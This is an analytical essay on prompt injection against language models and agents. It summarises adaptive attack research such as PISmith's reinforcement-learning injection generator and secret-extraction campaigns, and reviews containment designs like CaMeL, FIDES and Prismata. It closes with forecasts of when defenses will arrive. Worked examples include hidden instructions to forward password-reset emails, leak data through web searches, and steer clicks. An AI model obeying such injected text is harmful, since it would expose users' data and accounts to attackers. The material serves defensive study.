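Researchers usually first test a defense against a fixed list of attacks, and most defenses do well. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which David C cites. They tuned attacks to each of 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original published results, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

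Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of attack with *PISmith*, a small language model that learns to write injections by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. PISmith sends an injection to the defended model, receives only the response, and gets a reward of 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed.

A strong defense makes this training difficult, because nearly every attempt fails and the attacking model has nothing to learn from. It also tends to settle on minor variations of the first attack that works. The researchers made two changes. While successes are rare, the training rewards the attacking model for keeping its attempts varied. It also gives each success extra weight. If *r* is the share of attempts that succeed and *τ* is a threshold, the weight of a success when *r* is below *τ* is

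*γ* = 1 + (*γ*<sub>max</sub> − 1)(*τ* − *r*)/*τ*

With *γ*<sub>max</sub> = 5, a very rare success counts almost five times as much as usual, and the extra weight disappears once *r* reaches *τ*. Against Meta SecAlign, the full method succeeded on 87% of single attempts. That rate fell to 57% without the extra weight and to 9% without the reward for variety.

That result came after training on only 100 examples from one question-answering task, and the 87% is an average over 13 benchmarks. With ten attempts, PISmith succeeded in almost every case. The ready-made attacks that developers typically test against succeeded 4% to 7% of the time, so testing with only those would have made the same model look very secure.

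Yin and colleagues also tried PISmith on seven other defenses, including PromptGuard and a detector called DataSentinel, which was trained against a simulated attacker. None of them resisted the attacks while keeping the model about as useful as before. The ones that let few attacks succeed also blocked a lot of harmless material.

Agents were harder to attack when success required several correct steps. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, banking and travel bookings, and an attack counts only if the agent completes the attacker's task, such as sending money to the attacker's account. On this benchmark, PISmith's first version succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano on 24% of single attempts. After training on a wider range of agent tasks, it succeeded on 52%.

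These tests used small, cheap models, and their results don't apply directly to the most capable ones. PISmith also needs many failed attempts during training, which a watchful company might notice. But an attacker can practice on a downloaded model or their own account, where the victim won't see the failures.

### Nine defenses under sustained attack

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues measured how long common defenses last. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. They put three made-up secrets, such as an access token, into a system prompt and had a second AI system try to extract them. The attacking system sent ten attacks per round, kept the five that came closest to succeeding, rewrote them and added new ideas from a list of more than 40 strategies. The researchers tested nine configurations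 with more than 20,000 attacks, all of them direct injections typed in by the attacker.

After 25 rounds, most of the defenses looked fairly strong. The researchers then continued for up to 500 rounds, or until a response scored at least 0.9 on a scale where each secret was worth 0.3:

| Defense | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Filtering the attacker's input | 39 |
| Rules in the prompt against revealing secrets | 49 |
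| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| A stated order of priority in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules both before and after the user's text | 277 |
| Filtering the model's output | Never |

Against the defenses that broke, the attacker got little or nothing for dozens or hundreds of rounds, and then one response revealed almost everything. A company that stopped testing after a week without a serious leak would have no warning that its defense could fail this way. Many successful attacks disguised the request as part of an ordinary work task.

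The output filter was ordinary code that blocked any response containing text from the system prompt. It let nothing through in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. Deep and colleagues conclude that application code should enforce security, because the model is the part under attack. That advice is sound, but the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring program searched for the same text that the filter blocked. It was therefore unlikely to catch a leak that the filter missed. The researchers acknowledge that both would have missed an encoded secret.

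Developers must also specify in advance what this kind of filter should block, which is possible for three secrets but not for every harmful email an agent might send. So the result supports fixed rules in general more than output filters as a defense against indirect injection.

The combined defenses did better than the paper's headline suggests. With every defense except the output filter switched on, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted some information, but none extracted a secret. The worst response scored 0.1, about the value of the chatbot's name. Defenses that fail separately can therefore be useful together, although the test only shows this for as long as the researchers kept attacking.

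Deep and colleagues also attacked three models that had no added defense. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each leaked all three secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also leaked all three, but its worst response came only after 300 rounds. Damianakis and Psounis note that a model's vulnerability depends more on its family and training than on its general ability. An AI company's training can thus make attacks take many times more work even when it doesn't stop them.

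### What a 1% success rate means

For a fault that occurs at random, 1% may be tolerable. An attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 1%, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, a 50% chance in 69, and an 87% chance in 200. At *p* = 0.1%, the attacker needs about 700 attempts for a 50% chance, and 700 emails cost almost nothing to send.

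Real attempts aren't independent, and this usually helps the defender. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the formula, at least one of ten attempts should succeed 86% of the time, but the measured rate was only 78.6% even after 200 attempts. PISmith's first version shows the same pattern against GPT-5-nano. Single attempts succeeded 24% of the time, which by the formula should rise to 94% with ten attempts, but the measured rate was 38%.

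The likely reason is that some situations are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so repeated attempts at a hard one mostly fail. In the extreme case, a 1% success rate could mean that attacks always work in one situation out of a hundred and never in the rest, so retrying would gain an attacker nothing. But anyone who found the weak situation could exploit it against every customer with the same product. If a million agents read a page carrying that attack, all of them might obey it.

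System cards are therefore more useful when they give the success rate after many attempts as well as after one. Companies can also limit the number of failed attempts, but this works poorly against an attacker who practices elsewhere and needs only one successful attempt against the victim.

### Attack success rates in late 2026

Indirect injection remains much harder to stop than direct injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded a few hundred times as often as direct ones (about 2.87% versus 0.01%).

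Most published figures come from different tests, so comparing them can be misleading. According to ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article from a German IT company, indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5% of scenarios and against Claude Opus 5 in 4.8%. GPT-6 Sol's figure a month later was 2.87%, but the difference from Astra's may not reflect rapid progress at OpenAI, because the two are different models and nothing shows that they faced the same test. The benchmark results that Schneier quoted put Opus 5 at 2.0% even with 15 attempts, less than half of ctsd's figure.

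Comparisons within a single test are safer. Digital Applied (2026) reports one from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, in which coding agents faced adaptive attacks with 200 attempts per scenario. The attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against the newer Fable 5. On the benchmark that Schneier quoted, the success rate barely changed for OpenAI's models but fell by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. None of the web defenses improved that quickly. But even Anthropic's models haven't improved steadily. In the June card, Anthropic called Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, broadly comparable to its predecessors in resisting attacks on agents. Mythos 5 set a record on an outside benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, but on coding and computer-use tests it scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview.

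OpenAI's models improved later in the year. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, with higher rates in tests on agents. In September OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to ctsd, Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. The drop in the success rate from 0.05% to 0.01% is a fivefold improvement only if the attacks on both models were equally good.

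An agent's task can matter more than its model. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat, and all 6,000 emails in the public challenge that Willison described. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time, even with Anthropic's added safeguards on. Coding agents in restricted environments may therefore become safe enough for wide use well before agents that click through websites.

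## Can agents be made safe by limiting what they may do?

Engineers who build containment designs assume that the model will eventually follow an injected instruction, so they rely on the surrounding software to limit the harm. These designs work well when the effect of each action is known in advance, as with a tool for sending email, but much less well when the agent clicks through websites, where the effect of a click depends on the page.

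### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model sends the controller commands to fetch the email, store it as `$VAR1`, and have `$VAR1` summarized. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then sends a command to show `$VAR2` to the user. Because the privileged model handles only the variable names, an instruction hidden in the email never reaches it.

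The quarantined model's answer may go to the privileged model only if the controller can check it, for example against a short list of permitted categories. The assistant also must not display links or images from unapproved sites. An attacker could get the assistant to write private data into an image's address, and loading the image would send the data to the attacker.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model makes the rest pointless. An injection could also make the summary tell the user to paste encoded text, which might contain their private data, into a website.

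### One task in CaMeL

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out another weakness in the pattern and published a design called CaMeL that repairs it. Willison (2025) explains both in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. CaMeL also has a privileged and a quarantined model, but the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program before either model reads the outside data.

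Suppose a user asks, "Dana's latest email says who is organizing the camping trip. Send that person my packing list." The program might look like this:

```python
message = latest_email(sender="Dana")
organizer = ask_quarantined("Find the organizer's address", message, EmailAddress)
packing_list = read_file("packing-list.txt")
send_email(to=organizer, body=packing_list)
```

A special interpreter runs the program one line at a time:

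1. It fetches Dana's email and tags it as coming from an outside source.
2. It gives the email to the quarantined model, which must answer with an email address and nothing else. The address gets the same tag as the email, because it was derived from it.
3. It reads the packing list and tags it as the user's own file.
4. Before sending anything, it checks the rule for `send_email`, which might allow only recipients the user already trusts. If the address isn't on that list, the interpreter asks the user to approve it.

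Now suppose an attacker has hidden an instruction in Dana's email to find every password-reset message, forward them all to the attacker and delete the originals. None of this can happen, because the program has no line that searches or deletes mail, and the quarantined model, which reads the instruction, can't add one.

But the attacker can still change the address. If the hidden text gives `mallory@evil.example` as the organizer's address, the quarantined model may return it. In the two-model pattern, the packing list would go straight to the attacker. In CaMeL, the tag shows that the address came from an email, so the interpreter pauses for the user's approval. The user might approve without reading closely. The attacker could also name someone the user trusts, such as their boss, and under this rule the list would go there without approval.

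CaMeL thus gives an agent's plan some of the protection that a parameterized query gives a database command. The structure is fixed before the outside text arrives, and that text can only fill in values. The guarantee comes from the interpreter, so it holds even if the outside text manipulates the quarantined model. Willison called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed to offer strong guarantees. The quarantined model can also be small enough to run on the user's computer, which would keep private emails away from the company that runs the larger model.

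### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the agent plan one step at a time. FIDES attaches labels to all data and checks them before each important action.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sets out the usual labels. For integrity, data is either trusted (**T**) or untrusted (**U**), with **T** ⊑ **U**. When the agent combines data, the result gets the least upper bound of the labels, written ⊔, so

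**T** ⊔ **U** = **U**

and one untrusted email makes a whole summary untrusted. For secrecy, a label can list the people allowed to read a document, and combining two documents leaves only the readers they share:

{Ana, Ben} ⊔ {Ben, Cleo} = {Ben}

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. Once the model has read that email, everything in its context counts as untrusted, and a rule can forbid it from emailing anyone outside the company.

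On its own, the rule would stop an agent from doing much after it reads its first email from a stranger. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. If the planner needs to know something about the contents, a quarantined model can answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An injection can make that answer wrong, but the answer can't contain an instruction.

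With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. With the rules switched off, every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, let practical attacks through, so hiding data isn't enough without rules about actions. With the rules on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Hiding data selectively therefore lets an agent complete some of the tasks that the rules would otherwise prevent, and a better model seems to increase that number.

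Costa and colleagues also define which tasks are easy to protect. Let *S*(*d*) be all the sequences of tool calls and final replies that solve a task when the user's data is *d*. The task is data-independent if

⋂<sub>*d*</sub> *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data turns out to be. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" fails this test, because the agent can't know what to do until it has read the list. Anyone who can write to the list can then influence what the agent does, and no label can remove that influence without also making the request impossible.

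### When the only tool is a mouse

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to plan in advance for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, which seems impossible because the agent has to look before almost every click. A privileged model that never sees the screen writes a plan with branches for different situations, such as a cookie notice appearing or the browser already being open. A quarantined model looks at the screen to determine which branch applies.

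These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half the steps are fallbacks that a given run never uses. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of the leading models. That is a large loss, though smaller than one might expect from a planner that can't see the screen.

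An attacker can't add actions to the plan but can trick the agent into taking the wrong branch. For example, the plan may include a step to close any cookie notice. The agent then clicks an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice and lands on the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They could also alter an advertisement's pixels so that the quarantined model returned the wrong place to click while its explanation still looked reasonable.

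CaMeL's rules don't help when an agent works by clicking on a screen. A rule can forbid sending email to strangers, but the command `click(412, 230)` doesn't show whether the click will close a notice, delete a file or confirm a payment. Foerster and colleagues conclude that any defense against tricking an agent into the wrong click can make an attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out. They tested two defenses, one that compares the screenshot with the page's code and one that gets a second opinion from another model, and devised an attack against each.

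### A same-origin policy for agents

The web's same-origin policy restricts a script based on where it came from, so the browser doesn't have to judge what the script is trying to do. Trail of Bits proposes a similar rule for agents. The software keeps a list of the origins of everything the agent has read in a chat, and counts each file as a separate origin. If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. If the list has one origin, the agent may send requests only there. If it has several, the agent may send none, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model.

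Suppose a user wants to buy a tent and starts a new chat:

| Request | Origins read so far | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Open a shop's page about a tent | None | Yes |
| Put the tent in that shop's cart | The shop | Yes |
| Check the price at another shop | The shop | No |
| Pay on a payment company's site | The shop | No |

If the tent page contains a hidden instruction to open the user's bank account and send the balance to an attacker, the rule blocks both steps, whether or not anyone recognizes the instruction as an attack.

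But the rule also forbids comparing prices, which is one of the main reasons to want a shopping agent. It forbids copying a date from webmail into a calendar on another site, and paying an invoice that arrived as a PDF. Trail of Bits wants to treat web search as a tool with several origins, usable only while the list is empty. Read strictly, this means an agent could search the web but not open any of the results.

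Search needs this treatment because it can leak data. In tests, Trail of Bits got an agent to put private information into a Google search together with very rare words. The attacker could monitor searches for those words through a Google service for website owners. Trail of Bits also got the agent to look up nonexistent subdomains of an approved site, such as a user's name followed by `.wikipedia.org`. The lookup revealed the name to anyone watching the network, so a list of approved sites wouldn't have prevented this leak.

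The proposed rule is much stricter than the policy it is named after. Browsers mainly restrict what a page can read from other origins, not what it can send to them. An agent combines everything it reads in one context, so Trail of Bits restricts sending instead. The rule still doesn't stop attacks that stay within a single origin, a gap web developers would recognize. In the attack by Instagram message, the instruction and the private data are both on Instagram, and the stolen data can leave through Instagram's own chat.

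### Labels for parts of a page

Villa and Tan designed Prismata to address this gap. They call the attack cross-site prompting. Like cross-site scripting, it uses a legitimate site's own features against its visitors. In their example, a user asks an agent to order a bow tie, and a review on the product page contains an instruction for the agent to reset the user's password.

To protect Alice, software has to identify which button resets the password and which text is a review. That information can come only from the page, and the attacker wrote part of the page. A model that reads the whole page to label it could be misled by the same injection as the agent.

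Prismata avoids this by limiting the labeling model's input. A web page is a tree of nested elements, and for each button the model receives only the user's task and the path of enclosing elements from the top of the page down to that button. The review isn't on the path to the account settings, so it can't affect the model's decision that resetting a password is unrelated to buying a bow tie. Prismata then disables the button.

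A separate check handles paths that do contain outside text. It works down from the top and stops at the first sign that such text is coming, such as a heading that reads "Reviews". Everything below that point loses privileges and can't regain them. This follows a model of data integrity that Biba published in 1977. For an element *e*, the final permission is the stricter of the two results:

cap(*e*, task) = min(cap<sub>gate</sub>(*e*, task), cap<sub>Biba</sub>(*e*, task))

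An attacker therefore has to place text on the path to a useful button, with no warning sign above it. Villa and Tan looked for such places in 5,664 pages from real websites. Of 90,408 paths to untrusted content, 1,086 led on to something an agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those had no warning sign. All but 15 of the 94 led to ordinary links, which shouldn't change anything on a well-built site. The count is approximate because language models did the labeling. The low average is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can look for the rare site where the defense fails.

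Prismata cut the attack success rate to 0.7%. It also raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 4.5% to 23.0%, because the agent no longer followed fake pop-ups. In a smaller test with attacks adapted to Prismata, none succeeded, compared with 65% to 100% without it. But all the attacks in the main test were pop-ups, and the prototype handles only text, so an injection inside a picture would get past it. In a matched test on 20 tasks, Prismata raised the cost of running the models from $1.11 to $1.62, even though it reused many labels.

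### What browsers with agents have shipped

Chrome has the most developed isolation that a major browser maker has described. In December 2025 Google announced several new protections for the Gemini agent in Chrome, including Agent Origin Sets, which limit the origins the agent can interact with. Dataconomy's *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (2025) explains that these sets divide the sites relevant to a task into those the agent may only read and those where it may also act. Data from either group may be sent only to sites where the agent may act.

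Google's rule is looser than the one from Trail of Bits, and more useful. It would let an agent read the prices at two shops and buy from one, but a hostile page at one shop could then influence what the agent does at the other. The sets can keep out a banner ad, which usually comes from another origin, but they can't separate a shop's product description from the reviews below it.

Google also added a separate model that checks whether each action matches what the user wanted. Like Willison's privileged model, it is hard to inject because it isn't given the untrusted page, but it can still misjudge an action. Chrome also asks users to confirm some steps, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

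In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven browsers with agents and found that they differ widely in how much of the web the agent can reach. In the least restrictive browsers, they found, a successful injection lets a site use the agent to steal content from other origins. Four of the seven gave attackers some way around the same-origin policy, and the researchers carried out a working attack on one, according to the University of Washington, where both work. Kohlbrenner told the university that agents are "still open to attacks that human users wouldn't fall for."

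These four browsers have lost a protection that ordinary browsers have had since the 1990s, but restoring it may not be very hard. In June, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) addressed the same problem in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. They built a guard into the open-source browser BrowserOS and enforced the policy with little effect on performance, according to PulseAugur's short summary of the paper, *AI Agentic Browsers Violate Security Policy, New Guard Proposed*.

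### What protection costs

Most containment designs have been tested only against fixed lists of attacks. Many trained models and filters also looked secure in such tests until researchers adapted their attacks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) made this criticism in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* and tried an adaptive attack themselves. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent security tools on the same principle as the defenses they tested.

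They chose Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of rules. Developers can add Progent to an existing agent without rebuilding it. A language model writes the rules for each task and can loosen them as the agent learns more, so an attacker can target that model. The researchers adapted their injection to describe the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorized, hoping the model would permit it.

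The agent used a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives averages over three runs on parts of AgentDojo, and the tasks completed are those under the standard attack:

| Application | Attacks succeeding, no defense | With Progent | With Progent, adapted attack | Tasks completed, no defense | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
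| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

On average, the adapted attack did worse than the ordinary one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge. They tried only one handwritten attack, and its polite wording may have made the agent itself less likely to obey. They dismiss the rise in banking as within one standard deviation, but at 1.8 points it was larger than both standard deviations (0.7 and 1.3), though with three runs it may still be chance. They also didn't test an attack that uses only actions the rules already allow, which seems the most obvious way to beat such a system.

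The loss of usefulness is easier to see. With Progent, the agent completed as many banking tasks as before but only half as many office tasks in Workspace, where no attack had succeeded even without it. Progent also took about 15 times as many language model calls per task. A stronger model would probably write better rules, so these losses may be close to the worst case.

CaMeL did much better. With OpenAI's o3 model, it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The results for different designs come from different tests and models, so only the comparison within each row means much:

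| Design | Test | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 84% | 77% |
| Prismata | Simulated websites, no attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Progent | Parts of AgentDojo, small model | 45.2% | 27.1% |

These losses seem tolerable for a bank or a hospital. An ordinary customer choosing between two assistants might notice a drop from 84% to 77%, but would never see the attacks that failed.

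### Rules, approvals and leaks

The CaMeL paper says one of the system's main limitations is that users would have to specify security policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, writes that he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's cloud permissions system, so he doubts that ordinary people would manage such policies well. He hopes for good defaults and a clear interface.

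Default rules should work for common tools, since nearly everyone would accept a rule against emailing files to strangers. They are harder to write for unusual tools and for websites. Progent and Prismata leave that work to a model, which makes them easier to adopt, but part of the defense then depends on a model's judgment again. Prismata limits this risk by controlling the labeling model's input.

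Approval requests are a more serious problem. A cautious rule produces many of them, and in 2023 Willison expected people to click "OK" as fast as they could. Anthropic's later finding that Claude Code's users approved nearly every request supports this prediction. Trail of Bits similarly worries that showing users the exact text an agent is about to read could become "security theater" when the document is long.

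Designers can reduce how often agents ask users for approval. FIDES hides untrusted data from the planner, so fewer actions need approval. Researchers at several universities have also studied how people decide on permissions and trained a model to predict their decisions, according to the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab. Using such predictions to approve actions automatically would spare users many questions, but an attacker could look for harmful actions that the model wrongly predicts the user would allow. Willison raised this objection to automatic approval in his original post.

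The labels can also be wrong from the start. All these systems treat what the user types as trusted, so a user who pastes in a stranger's text gives it full authority. Narisetty and colleagues note that in the deployed form of FIDES, data with a forgotten label counts as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer, but every forgotten label would then break something.

Data can leak even when every label is right. CaMeL's researchers demonstrated two such leaks against their own system. In one, an attacker triggers an error that stops the program or not depending on a secret, so anyone who can tell whether it stopped learns something about the secret. Such leaks usually reveal little information at a time and take far more skill than hiding "forward all emails" in white text.

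Finally, containment does not protect against false information. If an injected document makes an agent write a misleading summary, the agent has taken no forbidden action, but the user may still act on the summary. The CaMeL paper explicitly leaves this problem out. An agent that has to act on what it reads, such as one that adds any meeting request in an email to the calendar, falls between the cases of false information and forbidden actions. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the area.

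One reply to most of these objections is to give up on an agent that can do anything. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper in which 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere deliberately design agents that can't perform arbitrary tasks. This is sensible for a company that wants an agent to answer support tickets, but it doesn't help companies that sell a general assistant, which have the most users.

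### How far containment has come

CaMeL is good enough to count as a described fix, which puts that milestone in spring 2025, just under three years after Preamble's report. Its gaps are comparable to those of output encoding, which counted as a fix for XSS in 2000. CaMeL reliably stops an injection from adding actions to a plan when the agent works through well-defined tools and someone has written suitable rules. Whether there is a fix for agents that browse the web is still in dispute, because Prismata is promising but only a prototype, and the adaptation of CaMeL to computer screens gives up too much.

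Platform support hasn't arrived, because the leading companies have shipped different parts of the defense. Chrome limits origins, and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits outgoing requests. Anthropic's auto mode relies mainly on another model's judgment, so it isn't containment in the same sense. Four browsers in the University of Washington study let agents get around the same-origin policy, so basic protection was still uneven in April 2026.

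Few people have strong containment by default. Lockdown Mode is optional. Chrome's origin limits are apparently built into its agent, so its users should get them automatically. These limits protect against an injection that tries to send data to an unrelated site, but not against one in a review that makes the agent misuse the shop where the user is already logged in.

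## Estimates from the web timelines, worked through

Prompt injection was named 4.2 years ago. Every major browser had a defense against clickjacking two years after it was named, while XSS and CSRF each took at least 16 years. A forecast from these cases therefore depends mostly on which of them prompt injection resembles and which defenses count.

### The intervals side by side

| | Clickjacking | CSRF | XSS | Prompt injection |
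|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public naming | September 2008 | June 2001 | February 2000 | September 2022 |
| Naming to described fix | 2 weeks | Fix came 13 months before the name | Same day | About 2.6 years, if CaMeL counts |
| Naming to platform support | 2 years | 17 to 22 years | 16 to 26 years | Not reached after 4.2 years |
| Naming to wide protection | 12 years | 16 years | Not reached after 26.8 years | Not reached after 4.2 years |

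The lower figure for CSRF is based on SameSite cookies, which Chrome and Firefox both supported by 2018. That date could shift by a few years. Krumnow and Sahin date support in the major browsers to 2016, while Willison's *Exploring the SameSite cookie attribute for preventing CSRF* did not report support in all modern browsers until August 2021. The higher figure is based on the Sec-Fetch-Site header, which Safari was the last major browser to add, in March 2023, according to Grudl's *A Quarter Century of CSRF. Now the Browser Finally Handles It*. Grudl, who created the web framework Nette, waited for Safari's support before using the header in Nette, which is a good reason to date platform support from the last major browser to add a feature.

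For XSS, the lower figure is based on CSP with nonces and the higher one on Trusted Types, which Firefox was the last to support. Firefox added that support in a version released on February 24, 2026 (Firefox, 2026), 26 years and three weeks after XSS was named.

The bottom row is less certain. The 12-year figure for clickjacking depends on counting Chrome's cookie default as wide protection. If only the framing headers count, the attack has gone 18 years without it. XSS is still open by any reasonable standard. Even Microsoft, which helped name it, dealt with more than 970 cases in its own services between January 2024 and mid-2025, according to its *Why XSS still matters* (2025).

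If defenses against prompt injection had arrived as quickly as those against clickjacking, every leading AI product would have offered one by September 2024. At the pace of the other two attacks, that would happen between 2038 and 2048. None of the three defenses reached platform support between 2 and 16 years after its attack was named, so they give no direct evidence about the next 12 years, the period most people want to know about.

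### Ranking the four cases

One way to get a probability from so few cases is to use only their order. If nothing known in advance made any of the four attacks likely to take longer than the others, prompt injection has a one in four chance of being the slowest to reach platform support.

But prompt injection has already taken longer than clickjacking, so it can't be the fastest of the four. Three places in the order remain, and the chance that it comes last rises to at least one in three. With *n* past cases, of which the new one has already outlasted *k*, the chance that it outlasts them all is at least

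1/(*n* + 1 − *k*)

The true figure is somewhat higher because prompt injection has already lasted 4.2 years, longer than the two years clickjacking took. If the probability between 2 and 16 years is spread evenly across that range, the chance that prompt injection comes last is 35%.

The lower and higher figures differ in which defenses they count. With the lower figures, the slowest web attack took 17 years to get platform support, so there is at least a one in three chance that platform support against prompt injection comes after 2039. With the higher figures, the slowest took 26 years, so there is at least the same chance that it comes after 2048.

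Prompt injection has so far gone without wide protection for less time than clickjacking, CSRF or XSS. There is at most a one in four chance that wide protection takes less than the 12 years it took for clickjacking, which would mean it arrives by late 2034. There is at least an even chance that it takes longer than it did for CSRF, which would put the date after early 2039. Nobody knows when wide protection against XSS will arrive, but the method can still use XSS because it is certain to be the slowest of the three.

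This method needs no theory of how defenses develop, but it assumes the four cases are interchangeable, and they aren't quite. The three web attacks involved the same browser makers and the same millions of site owners, while prompt injection mostly involves other companies. This difference is a reason to expect defenses against prompt injection to take either the longest or the shortest time of the four.

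### Estimating from age alone

The physicist J. Richard Gott proposed a method in 1993 that needs no past cases at all. Suppose that today is a random moment in the life of a problem, so that the share of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the problem is *T* years old, it will last more than *t* further years exactly when that share is less than *T*/(*T* + *t*). So

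Pr(more than *t* further years) = *T*/(*T* + *t*)

Gott thought of this rule in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He gave it an even chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years, or a third of its age to three times its age. It came down 20 years later, as Caves (2000) recounts in an earlier paper on Gott's rule.

With *T* = 4.2, there is an even chance that prompt injection will still lack a defense in early 2031, after another 4.2 years, and a one in four chance that it will lack one in mid-2039, after another 12.6. Other dates follow from the same formula:

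| By December of | Chance that a defense has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 19% |
| 2028 | 32% |
| 2031 | 54% |
| 2036 | 70% |
| 2046 | 83% |

Gott usually gave 95% ranges, which run from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times the present age. For prompt injection, that is about six weeks to 164 years.

It may seem odd that a problem should become harder to solve simply by getting older. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the rule doesn't require this. Suppose that the chance of a solution is the same every year, but nobody knows how high it is. Each year without a solution is evidence that the chance is low, so the expected wait grows even though the problem itself hasn't changed. If the yearly rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum *K*, the probability that the problem is still unsolved after *t* years is

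*S*(*t*) = (1 − *e*<sup>−*Kt*</sup>)/(*Kt*)

When *Kt* is large, this is close to 1/(*Kt*), and dividing *S*(*T* + *t*) by *S*(*T*) gives Gott's rule.

The choice of *K* matters for a problem this young. With a maximum rate of 1 per year, prompt injection has a 51% chance of lasting another 4.2 years, almost the same as Gott's figure. With a maximum of 0.2, the chance is 72%. If security problems of this kind never have more than about a one in five chance of being solved in a given year, we should expect a longer wait than the table suggests.

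Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects that Gott's argument works only while the age is unknown. Once the age is known, the forecast has to come from prior beliefs about how long such things last, excluding total durations shorter than that age. Gott's rule then follows from only one prior, in which probability density is inversely proportional to the square of the total duration. That prior is reasonable when there is no identifiable time scale, but dogs, for example, have a typical lifespan.

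To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. Six were over ten years old, and for each of these he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that the dog wouldn't live to twice its age. The rule gave each dog an even chance of doing so. Gott refused, and Caves would have won all six bets.

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Monton and Kierland defend the weaker claim that in many circumstances an older process is likely to have a longer future. They ask the reader to imagine knowing nothing about geysers and finding two, one that has been shooting for minutes and another for years. It would be much more surprising to see the older one stop. But they agree that Gott's method applies only when there is no evidence about how long such processes last, and they note that Gott accepted this too.

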